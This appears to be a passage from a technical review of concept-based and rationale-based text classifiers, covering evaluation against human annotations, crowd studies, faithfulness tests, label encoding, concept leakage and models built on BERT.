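When Bouchacourt and Denoyer trained EDUCE on one aspect at a time, its precision fell. Precision, counting the words selected by any slot, was 81% for appearance, 79% for smell and 50% for palate. Lei and colleagues' method reached 96%, 95% and 80% while selecting more of the text. The drop is consistent with the idea that the five ratings, and not only the concept loss, had kept EDUCE's slots on topic. Nobody has published results for EDUCE trained on the overall rating alone, which would be the direct comparison with ConRAT.

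### What aspect labels and a pretrained model add

*MARE* shows that a supervised model can get closer to the annotations. It starts from BERT, an early pretrained language model, and places one special token for each aspect in front of the review. It then assigns each word to one or more of these tokens, or to none. In the upper layers, words that share no aspect can't exchange information. The model trains on the aspects in turn, using the ratings for each.

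On the less correlated reviews, MARE's F1 was 92.5 for appearance, 92.0 for aroma and 82.0 for palate, averaging 88.8. On correlated reviews, where it selected a tenth of the text, its average was 77.4. ConRAT's average on the same three aspects was about half as high, with snippets of similar length.

Labels account for only part of this difference. YOFO, another model built on BERT, reached 86.5 on the less correlated reviews, ten points above the best of the other models in the comparison. MARE can also select separate passages and vary how much text it selects from review to review. For its best results, the researchers set the target amount close to the share of text the annotators had marked. ConRAT's snippets, by contrast, have the same length for every aspect. With ten-word snippets, its F1 for appearance could not exceed about 67 even if every selected word were correct.

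MARE's design also weakens the link between the highlighted words and the prediction. It keeps all the words in the lower layers and starts deleting them only at layer 9, when the remaining words' vectors can already contain information from the deleted ones. ConRAT's predictor, by contrast, receives only the snippets.

Neither Antognini and Faltings nor Bouchacourt and Denoyer report how much F1 or precision varied between runs for the slots they matched to aspects. For MARE, the standard deviation over three runs was 0.4 points for appearance, 0.3 for aroma and 1.3 for palate. If ConRAT's scores varied this little, its 2.5-point lead over InvRAT with ten-word snippets would be fairly secure. But small recurrent networks that make hard selections are probably less stable than a fine-tuned BERT.

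### Amazon reviews

In Antognini and Faltings's results for the Amazon reviews, the text after "pros:" is the evidence for a positive label and the text after "cons:" is the evidence against it. These roles are reversed for a negative label.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision, evidence for | F1, evidence for | F1, evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConRAT, one slot | 75.5 | 56.4 | 41.3 | – |
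| RNP-3P | 70.0 | 49.4 | 36.0 | – |
| InvRAT | 71.5 | 44.3 | 32.4 | – |
| RNP | 75.5 | 32.6 | 23.8 | – |
| Intro-3P | 75.2 | 22.1 | 16.2 | – |
| ConRAT, six slots pruned to two | 75.4 | 50.0 | 36.6 | 23.6 |
| CAR | 73.6 | 33.0 | 24.2 | 32.2 |

ConRAT's best score, 41.3, comes from the version with a single slot, which isn't a concept-based model in any useful sense. With one slot, the diversity penalty has no pairs to compare, and the overlap penalty only discourages a snippet from running past the end of the review. This version is very close to RNP and has the same accuracy, but the two differ by 17.5 points of F1. The selector or the way the generator samples may explain some of this gap, but so may chance, because only 471 reviews have annotations and the researchers report one figure per model. Whatever the cause, one can infer little from this result about the value of dividing an explanation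 into concepts.

RNP and Intro-3P predicted the label more accurately than RNP-3P and InvRAT but agreed much less with the annotations. This is possible because the lists after "pros:" and "cons:" are only part of each review. A sentence such as "I returned it after a week" predicts a negative rating very well but might appear in neither list.

CAR leads by 8.6 points on evidence against the label. It is trained to find such evidence, whereas ConRAT finds it only as a by-product. Averaged over both kinds of evidence, ConRAT is slightly ahead, with 30.1 to CAR's 28.2. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers decided which of ConRAT's two remaining slots held the evidence against the label. If they used the sign of each slot's contribution, the score would test whether the explanation presents complaints as complaints. If they chose the slot that better matched the annotation, the test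 would be easier.

As with the beer reviews, the text itself may reveal which passages were annotated. Antognini and Faltings don't mention removing the headings "pros:" and "cons:" from the reviews. If the headings remained, a generator could use them to find the annotated passages.

### The crowd study

Comparing snippets with annotations doesn't show whether people understand the snippets, so Antognini and Faltings showed Mechanical Turk workers one snippet from a beer review with all other words hidden. The workers guessed which of the five aspects it was about and whether the sentiment was positive or negative. A guess counted as correct only if both parts were right, so random guessing would succeed 10% of the time.

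The study used 100 reviews for each combination of aspect, model and snippet length, half of them positive. With five models and lengths of 10 and 20 words, this makes 5,000 snippets, and a further 2,500 tested five-word snippets. The workers were native English speakers from four countries with at least 98% of their earlier work approved. They succeeded in the following percentages of cases:

| Model | $\ell=10$ | $\ell=20$ |
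|---|---|---|
| ConRAT | 31.3 | 30.6 |
| InvRAT | 30.4 | 28.9 |
| RNP | 28.2 | 23.3 |
| RNP-3P | 22.0 | 22.9 |
| Intro-3P | 18.5 | 16.3 |

Each percentage is based on 500 snippets and has a sampling error of about two points, which is too large to tell whether ConRAT or InvRAT is better at either length. ConRAT used no aspect labels, yet its leads over RNP-3P and Intro-3P are too large to be chance, as is its lead over RNP with 20-word snippets.

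Success rates were low in absolute terms. Workers got the right answer from about one ConRAT snippet in three, although Antognini and Faltings write of one example review that "humans will easily predict the aspect label and its polarity" from the snippets. Doubling the snippets' length raised ConRAT's F1 from 28.0 to 44.9, but the workers' success rate fell slightly.

The task may have been part of the problem. Antognini found that aroma and palate caused the most errors for every model, and suggests that people confuse them with taste. A snippet such as "caramel and dark fruit" could describe either a smell or a flavour. Giving the same workers sentences that the annotators had marked would have shown how well people can do the task. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the rate of 31% reflects poor snippets, difficult questions or both.

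### Human highlights as a standard

The beer annotations record what each sentence is about. The two annotators agreed closely on this, but nobody asked them which sentences justified the overall rating. A slot that picked only neutral remarks about smell would get a perfect score for aroma. ConRAT's scores on beer reviews therefore measure how well it separates topics more than how well it identifies reasons. The Amazon annotations are closer to reasons, since the reviewers wrote the lists themselves.

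When researchers ask people to mark their reasons, the results vary more. *Disagreeing Rationales* reports agreement on two collections of social media posts as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. In the English collection, HateXplain, three annotators per post reached 0.42 on whether a post was hateful, offensive or normal and 0.49 on which words showed it. In a Brazilian collection, two experts reached 0.75 on the label and 0.62 on the words.

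Agreement depends on the task and on how researchers collect the highlights. *Learning to Explain* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.84 for the sentiment of sentences from film reviews, where a word like "terrible" often determines the answer, and 0.64 for judgements of grammar. In both cases, two people checked highlights that a language model had proposed. Starting from the same proposal probably raised their agreement.

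People can agree on the reason and still highlight different words. In *LiTEx* (2025), two annotators received 201 examples from e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. They also received the correct label and a written explanation, and marked the words that supported it. The study measures overlap by dividing the number of words that both people marked by the number that either marked. The overlap was 0.889 between the two annotators, but only 0.659 and 0.712 between each of them and the dataset's original highlights. For a single example,

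$$F_1=\frac{2\,\text{overlap}}{1+\text{overlap}},$$

so the comparison with the original highlights corresponds to an F1 of roughly 0.8. If careful people who know the intended reason score 0.8, a model that scores 0.8 may have no real errors left to correct.

Two judgments can also share a label but differ in their reasons. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) compares explanations from annotators who judged statements against a text and against an image. Sometimes an annotator judged a statement false both times, but for different reasons. Annotators rarely gave the same reason for different labels, doing so in 14 of 850 pairs. In one of these, the annotator found no evidence that a scene was in Colorado, and treated this once as leaving the question open and once as a contradiction.

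With several annotators per document, researchers have to combine the highlights, and their choice affects the score. Suppose three people read "excellent aroma of dark fruit". One marks all five words, one marks "aroma of dark fruit" and one marks only "dark fruit". If a model selects "dark fruit", its F1 depends on the rule:

| Words that count as the human rationale | Number of words | F1 |
|---|---|---|
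| Marked by anyone | 5 | 0.57 |
| Marked by a majority | 4 | 0.67 |
| Marked by everyone | 2 | 1.00 |

Keeping only the words that every annotator marked may discard useful evidence. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) compared the strictest and most generous rules for keeping words on HateXplain, and its results suggest that the words that only some annotators marked help a classifier recognise hate speech.

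The choice of score can reverse a ranking. *Disagreeing Rationales* trained one classifier on the majority's highlights and another on graded highlights, which give a word more weight when more people marked it. On a score that requires a minimum overlap with the human highlight, the majority version got 0.14 and the graded version 0.50. On a score for how well the model ranks the marked words above the others, the majority version got 0.75 and the graded version 0.44. ConRAT's masks only include or exclude words, so they can't show that some words in a snippet matter more than others.

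Overlap is also an imperfect measure of what people find convincing. Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Interpretation*, call it "span agreement" instead of plausibility for this reason. In a sample that people rated, its correlation with perceived plausibility was 0.67. They also asked language models to explain their answers to non-English texts, either in the language of the text or in English. For reasoning tasks, the models' English explanations often chose evidence that overlapped more with the human highlights but was less faithful, in that removing it changed the models' answers less often.

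Explanations can also be evaluated without human highlights, by testing whether they help to predict what a model will do next. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had a language model predict how another model would answer a new question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of an earlier answer. Naming the most influential sentence increased the share of exactly correct predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points for the three models tested. Naming the most influential words changed that share by about one point at most, probably because isolated words lack context.

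The crowd workers who judged ConRAT had a different task, which was to guess the reviewer's opinion. A study could apply Hong and Roth's standard by showing people ConRAT's snippets and contributions for one review, then asking them what the model would predict for an edited version. It should include reviews that ConRAT gets wrong, because people who infer the correct rating from those snippets would miss the model's mistake.

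## Whether the explanation shows what the model used

ConRAT's snippets can match human annotations without accounting for its predictions. The case that they do account for them rests on the model's structure. The log-odds of a positive prediction, $L(x)$, are the sum of the concepts' contributions, each computed from one snippet:

$$L(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k\big(M_k(x)\odot x\big).$$

If two reviews yield the same snippets in the same positions, they get the same prediction, whatever else the reviews contain. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) call this property of rationale models the "certification of exclusion" in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*.

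The guarantee doesn't cover the choice of snippets, however, because each mask $M_k(x)$ depends on the whole review.

### A generator that signals the label

Suppose every review in a collection contains both "from a bottle" and "into a glass", and half the reviews are positive. The generator processes the whole review and detects its sentiment from the remarks about taste and aroma. It then selects "from a bottle" if the review is positive and "into a glass" if it is negative. The predictor only has to learn which phrase goes with which label.

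| | Share of positive reviews | Information about the label |
|---|---|---|
| The review contains "from a bottle" | 50% | 0 bits |
| The generator selects "from a bottle" | 100% | 1 bit |

The predictor uses only the selected words, and their contribution equals the output. A reader would still learn nothing about why the review counts as positive, because the explanation omits the remarks that made it so. The slot is even coherent, since it always describes how the reviewer served the beer. ConRAT's two penalties don't prevent this, because they compare slots with one another and don't use the label.

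A snippet's position can also carry a signal. ConRAT's masks set the other words to zero but leave the snippet where it was, so a recurrent network could learn to count the zeros before it. In a 184-word review, the start position can convey up to $\log_2 184\approx 7.5$ bits, more than the one bit needed for a two-class label.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) reports an extreme case with L2X, a method that jointly trains a generator that selects a fixed number of features and a predictor that classifies from them. On images of handwritten digits, L2X classified 96.0% correctly when the generator could select only one of the 784 pixels. A single pixel's value carries almost no information about which digit an image shows, so the generator must have recognised the digit and encoded it in the pixel's location.

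They also proved that such codes can be the best solution to the training problem. If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, a model penalized for each selected feature will select at most one at the optimum. ConRAT has no such penalty because its snippets have a fixed length, so its loss favours neither a code nor an honest selection if both predict equally well.

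A milder problem arises when one feature determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues created three datasets in which the sign of one number determined which of two formulas produced the label. Three methods that train both networks together selected this number in only 24% to 62% of cases. They could omit it because the choice of the other features already revealed which formula applied. The same problem would arise if ConRAT's generator selected the remark about a thin body only when the taste was bad, because the reader would not see that the taste had mattered.

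### Training and testing on random selections

A predictor can't learn a code if the selections it trains on carry no message. Jethani and colleagues therefore train an evaluator, EVAL-X, on randomly masked inputs:

$$\max_{\eta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\;\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\log q_\eta(y\,|\,m(x,r))\big].$$

Here $m(x,r)$ hides part of the input, and $r$ includes each feature with probability one half, regardless of the input. The evaluator learns to predict the label from any subset of features alone. Given the pixels L2X selected, the evaluator was 11.4% accurate, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

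REAL-X uses the same idea for training. Its predictor learns from random selections, and its generator has to find features that let this predictor predict correctly. On the digits, REAL-X reached an accuracy of 93.8%, and 86.7% when its selections were evaluated with EVAL-X. It also selected the deciding number in every synthetic example. A version for ConRAT could train the predictor on snippets with random start positions, so that "from a bottle" would have no effect on the prediction.

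But random selections don't expose every code. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, found two simple encoding schemes that get the best possible scores from EVAL-X. An invented example shows how. 60% of reviews that mention a "nice aroma" are positive, 60% of those that mention a "thin body" are negative, and reviews with both phrases are evenly split. When a review has both, a generator that has correctly predicted the rating from other text selects "nice aroma" if the rating is positive and "thin body" if it is negative. EVAL-X then predicts the right label for these reviews every time, although each phrase alone predicts it no more than 60% of the time.

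This form of encoding is harder to notice than the bottle and the glass because the selected words are real evidence. The generator selects them to fit a prediction it made by other means. This could happen in an aroma slot whenever a reviewer both praises and criticises the smell.

*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines encoding by a conditional dependence, and both examples fit the idea behind this definition. Once we know that a review contains "from a bottle", learning that the generator selected the phrase should tell us nothing more about the label, but in the toy example the label can be read from the selection alone. Puli and colleagues proved that EVAL-X and two other scores do not rank explanations without encoding above those with it. Their own score, STRIPE-X, does, and they used it to find encoding in explanations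 that language models had generated for the sentiment of film reviews.

### Accidental signals in clean data

A generator can develop such a code even without correlations in the data. Liu and colleagues removed accuracy from the generator's training objective to show how a code could begin. The generator then selected an essentially random 10% of each beer review, and they trained a predictor to recognise the aroma rating from these words.

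The predictor was about 95% accurate on the training reviews, close to the accuracy of a predictor that read the full text. But the selected words contained little real evidence, since the full-text predictor was only about 58% accurate when given them. The first predictor had therefore learned to treat irrelevant patterns as signs of a good or bad aroma.

It didn't generalise well to validation reviews, which suggests that it had largely memorised coincidences. So this experiment alone doesn't demonstrate a code that works on new text. Such a code can arise when the generator is also trained for accuracy. If the predictor has learned to associate full stops with positive ratings, the generator can reduce the loss by selecting full stops in positive reviews and avoiding them in negative ones. This signal also works on new reviews, because the generator can tell positive from negative reviews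 using the rest of the text.

Liu and colleagues show a beer review with a positive appearance rating. The review describes a murky, honey-coloured beer, but a standard rationale model selected only ".". They admit they picked a striking example, and they accept that such a selection can be faithful to the model's prediction. But they object that it isn't the reason for the label, and they follow Jacovi and Goldberg in asking that an explanation also fit its "social attribution", roughly what people take it to mean.

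Their remedy adds a third network, the attacker. It selects words from a review so that the predictor gives the wrong label, while the predictor learns to be undecided about those words:

$$\text{attacker: } \min\; H_c\big(1-Y,\,f_p(f_a(X))\big)$$

$$\text{predictor: } \min\; H_c\big(Y,\,f_p(f_g(X))\big)+H_c\big([0.5,0.5],\,f_p(f_a(X))\big).$$

Here $H_c$ is the cross-entropy, $f_p$ is the predictor, and $f_g$ and $f_a$ are the selections by the generator and the attacker. In the toy example, the attacker selects "from a bottle" in a negative review, and the predictor wrongly classifies the review as positive. The last term pushes the prediction for that phrase towards 0.5, so the phrase no longer works as a code. Genuine praise is harder for the attacker to exploit because many negative reviews don't contain any.

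Some do, and there the attacker can select real praise and teach the predictor to doubt it. Suppose that praise appears in a share $a$ of positive reviews and a share $b$ of negative ones, and that both networks select it wherever they find it. The predictor's best probability for praise is then

$$\frac{a\cdot 1+b\cdot 0.5}{a+b}\;\ge\;0.75\quad\text{if } a\ge b.$$

The predictor therefore still treats praise as positive, but with less confidence. In a model such as ConRAT, which is meant to show complaints in favourable reviews, the remedy would probably weaken those complaints' contributions without reversing their signs.

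The attacker succeeded very often against an ordinary rationale model. With the remedy, its success rate fell to around 50%, the rate expected if the predictor were guessing. F1 against human annotations rose in all nine settings on beer reviews, by 0.9 to 9.0 points, though each figure comes from a single random seed. The attack rate is better evidence of faithfulness than F1, because F1 measures agreement with people.

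The study didn't test a model with several concept slots, but ConRAT would allow a simpler version of the attack. ConRAT's predictor scores each snippet separately, so researchers could take a negative review and compute the contribution of every possible snippet, about 184 per slot in an average review. People could then read the snippets with strongly positive contributions, and if most were phrases like "from a bottle", that would indicate a code.

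### Leakage through concept values

A second objection is that if the concept value used for the prediction is a number between 0 and 1, it can convey more than whether the concept is present. Most research on this objection uses concept bottleneck models, which predict concepts that people have labelled in advance and then predict the outcome from them.

For example, suppose half of all reviews are positive, half praise the aroma, and the two properties agree in 80% of reviews. A model might output these values for "aroma praised":

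| | Positive review | Negative review |
|---|---|---|
| Aroma praised | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Aroma not praised | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Every value is correct when rounded to 0 or 1. But the unrounded value also reveals the rating, and the final layer can use that information. A user who reads 0.7 as moderate confidence that the reviewer praised the aroma would misunderstand the model.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure this extra information. With $c$ for the true concepts and $\hat c$ for the model's values, leakage is

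$$I(y;\hat c\,|\,c)=H(y\,|\,c)-H(y\,|\,\hat c,c).$$

The first entropy is the uncertainty about the label once the true concepts are known, and the second is what remains after also learning the model's values. To estimate the leakage, one trains a classifier on $c$ and another on both $c$ and the model's values, then subtracts the second's test loss from the first's. In the example, knowing whether the reviewer praised the aroma leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the rating. The model's values remove all of it, so the leakage is 0.72 bits. In simulations, the estimates generally fell as the researchers built in less leakage, but a few were negative, which the true leakage can't be.

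Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, instead score each concept by how much more its value says about the label than the true concept does:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i=\max\left(0,\;\frac{I(\hat c_i,y)-I(c_i,y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

This again gives $(1-0.28)/1=0.72$ in the example, because the true concept can also be recovered from the model's value. A companion score measures how much information one concept's value gives about the other concepts, beyond what the true values would give.

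High accuracy doesn't rule out this problem. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on images of simple shapes, and both predicted every concept and label correctly. When the researchers replaced the predicted concept values with the true ones, one model stayed just as accurate, but the other's accuracy fell by 67 points because its final layer had relied on extra information in the predicted values. Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this kind of accuracy loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

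They also found that removing some of the labelled concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and that using a linear final layer for a task that isn't linear increased it in 7 of 9. The second result is relevant to ConRAT and EDUCE because when a plain sum can't represent an interaction between concepts, training could improve predictions by encoding that interaction in the concepts themselves.

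### The dispute over incomplete concepts

In practice, a list of concepts rarely contains everything that matters for a prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, therefore argues that some leakage is necessary. If the input $X$ says more about the label than the concepts $C$ do, then $I(Y;X\,|\,C)>0$, and a model restricted to pure concepts can't use that information. The paper calls leakage benign when each concept's representation splits into two parts. One part carries the concept's own information and changes when a user corrects the concept. The other, $R$, supplies what the list lacks:

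$$I(Y;R\,|\,C)\approx I(Y;X\,|\,C).$$

The main experiment classified photographs of birds by species using only 22 concepts. A model without leakage got 47.6% right. A model with 500 additional unlabelled values got 73.3% right and predicted the concepts about as well as the first model. Correcting its concepts also improved its accuracy, as long as training included a term for the prediction loss when every concept has its true value. Without this term, several leaky models hardly responded to corrections.

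Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the leaky model and the model without leakage shared 4.3 of the five, while two models without leakage, trained from different random starts, shared 4.5.

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega point out that training requires a value to predict its concept but doesn't stop it from encoding other information. In the worst case, it could encode the entire input. They argue that this makes the values harder to interpret, and a user who corrects one might change other information without knowing it. To prevent this, they add a penalty that makes each value predictable from its concept alone, which removes the extra information.

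The defence is stronger on corrections than on explanations. Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that users can't fully reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning, but replies that with incomplete concepts no model can fully explain its predictions. This is true of explaining why a bird belongs to a species, but less convincing for explaining why a model gave its output, because the output of a model that uses only 22 pure concepts depends on nothing else, even when it is wrong. The leaky model's 26-point advantage comes from information that its concepts don't show. Comparing the five largest weights doesn't show how much the 500 unlabelled values contribute together, since many small terms can outweigh a few large ones.

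Someone who wants accurate predictions and the ability to correct them may accept benign leakage, but someone who needs to know why the model rejected an application would need at least a separate figure for the part of the decision that the concepts don't explain.

### Leakage without concept labels

These experiments used labelled concepts, mostly with images or tables of numbers, and computing the measures requires the true concept $c$. In ConRAT and EDUCE, people name the concepts only after training, so whether a slot leaks depends on the name it is given. For example, a slot that selects the verdict leaks heavily if someone names it "taste", but not at all if they name it "overall verdict".

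EDUCE passes on only zeros and ones, which carry less information than decimals. But ten presence scores are still more than enough to encode a handful of classes, and only training ties them to a meaning. Without its concept loss, EDUCE remained accurate even though its concepts had become hard to tell apart.

ConRAT's predictor receives whole snippets, which can carry far more information than a number such as 0.7. But a reader can inspect the words in a snippet, which is impossible with a number. Off-topic text in a snippet is therefore leakage that a reader can see. With ten-word snippets, such text made up about two thirds of ConRAT's aroma slot.

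The beer reviews would allow a direct estimate, because reviewers rated the aroma separately. With $r$ for the aroma rating, $y$ for the overall rating and $c_k$ for the aroma slot's contribution, one could train two classifiers to estimate

$$I(y;c_k\,|\,r)=H(y\,|\,r)-H(y\,|\,r,c_k).$$

A large value would mean that the slot's contribution contains much more information about the overall rating than the reviewer's opinion of the aroma does. Part of the difference could be harmless, since a sentence about aroma may contain more information than a star rating. Computing the same estimate for the sentences that annotators marked as about aroma would show how much to allow for this.

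### Tests that delete text

Two common tests of faithfulness change the input and measure how confident the model remains. Let $f(\hat y\,|\,x)$ be its probability for the class it originally predicted, $e$ the highlighted words and $x\setminus e$ the text without them. In the form that Hsia and colleagues use, where higher is better for both,

$$\text{sufficiency}=f(\hat y\,|\,e)-f(\hat y\,|\,x),$$

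$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(\hat y\,|\,x)-f(\hat y\,|\,x\setminus e).$$

Sufficiency is low if the highlighted words don't support the prediction on their own, and comprehensiveness is low if the prediction changes little without them. Low comprehensiveness can mean that the model used other words or that the review repeats a point. If a reviewer praises the taste twice and the model used only the first remark, deleting that remark may change little because the model can use the second.

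Neither test detects the code with the bottle and the glass. Suppose the model predicts a positive rating with probability 0.95. With only "from a bottle" as input, the generator selects the phrase again and the probability stays at 0.95, so sufficiency is 0, close to the maximum of 0.05. If deleting the phrase lowers the probability to 0.5, comprehensiveness is 0.45. These scores look good because the predictor does depend on the phrase.

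For ConRAT, the result also depends on which parts of the model run again. If the snippets stay fixed and only the predictor runs, sufficiency is always 0, because the snippets are the predictor's only input. The test becomes informative when the generator and selector also process the shortened text.

Text with words removed differs from what people normally write, so a model's output may change because the input is unusual. Hsia and colleagues exploited this by adding a second network that recognised whether a text was intact, contained only the highlighted words, or had those words removed. The system used the original model for intact film reviews. For the other two kinds of text, it reported whatever confidence would produce the best score.

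This trick raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 for highlights based on attention weights, although the predictions and highlights for intact reviews stayed the same. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can't add up to more than 1. Their total reached 0.77 for random highlights with the trick, compared with 0.37 for the best method without it.

The result shows that the scores partly measure how a model handles damaged text, though nobody suggests that ConRAT contains such a detector. Deletion affects ConRAT's generator more than its predictor, because the generator trained only on complete reviews while the predictor trained on isolated snippets. Retraining on the shortened texts would make them familiar, but it would also mean testing a different model. Jethani and colleagues add that a retrained model can learn the code as well.

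### Removing a concept and editing the rest

Setting a concept's presence score to zero leaves the text intact and changes the log-odds by exactly the stated contribution, but this would be as true of "from a bottle" as of a real reason. Deleting the snippet's words from the review and running the whole model again is a harder test:

$$\Delta_k = L(x)-L(x\setminus x_k).$$

Suppose the aroma snippet contributes +1.8. After it is deleted, the generator selects another remark about the smell, which contributes +1.5, and the other slots stay the same. Then $\Delta_k$ is only 0.3. The +1.8 is still correct for the original calculation, but a reader who expected the prediction to depend heavily on that one remark would be wrong.

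To detect signals from the generator, one has to leave the snippets alone and change the text around them:

$$D = L(x)-L(x'),$$

where $x'$ contains the same snippets in the same positions but different words elsewhere. If the generator selects the same snippets again and the selector keeps the same scores, $D$ is zero. Any other value shows that words outside the explanation affected the prediction. In the toy example, replacing "delicious" with "disgusting" makes the generator switch from the bottle to the glass, and the prediction reverses.

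A person or a language model can write such edits as ordinary sentences, which avoids the damaged text that deletion produces. Some changes in the prediction are legitimate. If the edit adds a stronger remark about the aroma, the generator should select that remark, and the new explanation will show why the prediction changed. A changed prediction is a warning sign when the new snippets don't explain the change to a reader.

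## Concept layers built on pretrained language models

ConRAT and EDUCE train small recurrent networks for each task. More recent models keep the same parts (evidence, concepts and a simple output layer) but take their text representations from a pretrained language model such as BERT.

This changes what a mask can hide. BERT computes the vector $h_i$ of each token from the entire text, so averaging the vectors of the selected tokens $R$ gives

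$$h_R=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}h_i(x_1,\dots,x_n),$$

which still depends on every word. In "poured into a glass, and absolutely delicious", the vectors for "into a glass" can already record that the reviewer liked the beer. MARE has the same weakness. ConRAT's guarantee, that unselected words never reach the predictor, doesn't hold for such models.

### A rationale first, then concepts

CLARITY, which Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Connecting Concept Layers and Rationales to Enhance Language Model Interpretability*, masks the encoder's output in this way. It selects one passage of 5 to 25 tokens, averages the token vectors and maps the average to a list of concept activations $C$ between 0 and 1. A classifier then predicts the label from $C$. Each concept in ConRAT has its own snippet, but CLARITY's concepts all share one passage, so a reader learns which words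 the concepts came from but not which word activated which concept.

Training minimises four terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_{\text{cls}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}+\lambda_{\text{cont}}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}|R_{i+1}-R_i|+\lambda_{\text{div}}\big\|WW^\top-I\big\|+\lambda_{\text{sparse}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparsity}}.$$

The first term is the prediction loss, and the second counts switches between selected and unselected tokens, as in the model of Lei and colleagues. The third is meant to keep the concepts distinct. It has the same form as ConRAT's overlap penalty, but $W$ contains the weights that define the concepts, so the term does not compare texts. The last term keeps the passage near a target share of the text, usually 20%, and discourages the model from activating many concepts at once.

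Concepts with perpendicular weights can still be dependent. Suppose an activation is the sigmoid of a dot product with the concept's weights, and two concepts have weights $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Then $WW^\top=I$ and the penalty is zero. If the encoder produces the vector $(3,3)$ for every positive review and $(-3,-3)$ for every negative one, both concepts have an activation of 0.95 on positive reviews and 0.05 on negative ones, so a reader who has seen one concept's activation learns nothing new from the other's.

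Similarly, Bailleux and colleagues found that the ten most active concepts in CLARITY were active in exactly the same 20 examples. On restaurant reviews, one concept had an activation of 0.87 or 0.88 whether the attribute was food, service, ambiance or noise. They suggest that the concepts work more like a group vote than like separate features, and that the diversity term may be too weak. Their ablations don't include a version without that term.

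Accuracy hardly suffers. With BERT as the encoder, Bailleux and colleagues report these figures:

| Dataset | BERT alone | CLARITY |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | 91.0 | 90.8 |
| DBpedia | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| CEBaB restaurant reviews | 78.9 | 79.1 |
| Yelp, positive or negative | 96.2 | 96.2 |

With a smaller encoder, DistilBERT, average accuracy over five datasets was 90.6% when the passage covered 20% of the text, 89.9% at 10% and 89.7% at 50%. Keeping only the top three concepts lowered the average to 89.4%, though accuracy on DBpedia was still 98.7%. If those three concepts were the same for every entry, their presence or absence could distinguish only eight cases, fewer than DBpedia's 14 categories. The model would then have to use the exact activation values to tell the categories apart, which is a form of leakage.

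With DistilBERT as its base and a selected passage containing 20% of the text, the model made the same prediction from the passage alone as from the full text for 94% of DBpedia entries, 92% of news articles and 83% of restaurant reviews. In the other cases, words outside the passage affected the prediction. In 42% of these failures, the passage lacked implicit information found outside it.

### What the optional parts do to the bottleneck

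Bailleux and colleagues describe CLARITY as predicting "using only those concepts", but the design includes an optional skip connection. When it is on, the classifier also receives $h_{\text{text}}$, the encoder's summary vector for the whole text. With a linear classifier, the class scores become

$$\hat y = V_C\,C+V_H\,h_{\text{text}}+b .$$

With the skip connection on, the classifier also receives DistilBERT's summary vector, which has 768 numbers, against 50 concepts in the model for film reviews. People normally fine-tune such a vector to classify texts on its own, so the classifier can do without the concepts. The loss slightly favours this, because switching every concept off reduces the sparsity term. The active concepts would then describe the text without explaining the prediction. The paper doesn't specify whether the skip connection was on for the published accuracies.

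An intervention can reveal the problem by setting a concept's activation to 0 or 1, holding everything else fixed and measuring the change in the predicted probability. In four of five examples, changing any of the top concepts left the probability of a positive label close to 1. In the fifth, the probability was near 0 whichever concept was changed, which Bailleux and colleagues interpret as the interventions reversing the prediction. But the same result would appear if the model had classified that text as negative from the start and the interventions had no effect. Such insensitivity could be due to an active skip connection, redundant concepts, or probabilities so close to 1 that even a large change in the log-odds barely changes them.

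The second option is a learned symmetric matrix of interactions between concepts, which covers 1,225 pairs when there are 50 concepts. It raised accuracy by 2.1% on difficult texts but lengthened training by 18% and made the explanations less clear. The classifier still receives only concepts, so its predictions still depend only on them. But the matrix is part of the step that computes the activations, so the value for "formal language" may rise because the text contains technical terms. Readers can therefore no longer assume that a high activation comes from the concept's own evidence.

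CLARITY's concepts have no names. Bailleux and colleagues refer to them by number, such as Concept 12, so a user would have to interpret them from examples, as with ConRAT.

### Sparse autoencoders

One can look for concepts that a language model already represents instead of training new ones together with a classifier. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, which expresses each of the model's internal vectors as a sum of a few learned directions.

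A vector of two numbers can represent three concepts, provided that few are active at once. Suppose a model represents the concepts by the directions $d_1=(1,0)$, $d_2=(-0.5,\,0.87)$ and $d_3=(-0.5,\,-0.87)$, which are 120 degrees apart. A text that expresses the second concept with strength 2 has the internal vector $h=(-1,\,1.73)$. Neither number in $h$ corresponds to a concept. However, the dot products of $h$ with the three directions are −1, 2 and −1, so keeping only the largest recovers the right concept and strength, and $2d_2$ reproduces $h$. If all three concepts were equally strong, their directions would cancel to zero.

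A sparse autoencoder learns such directions from data. With $h$ for the internal vector and $z$ for the activations of the learned features, it computes

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}},$$

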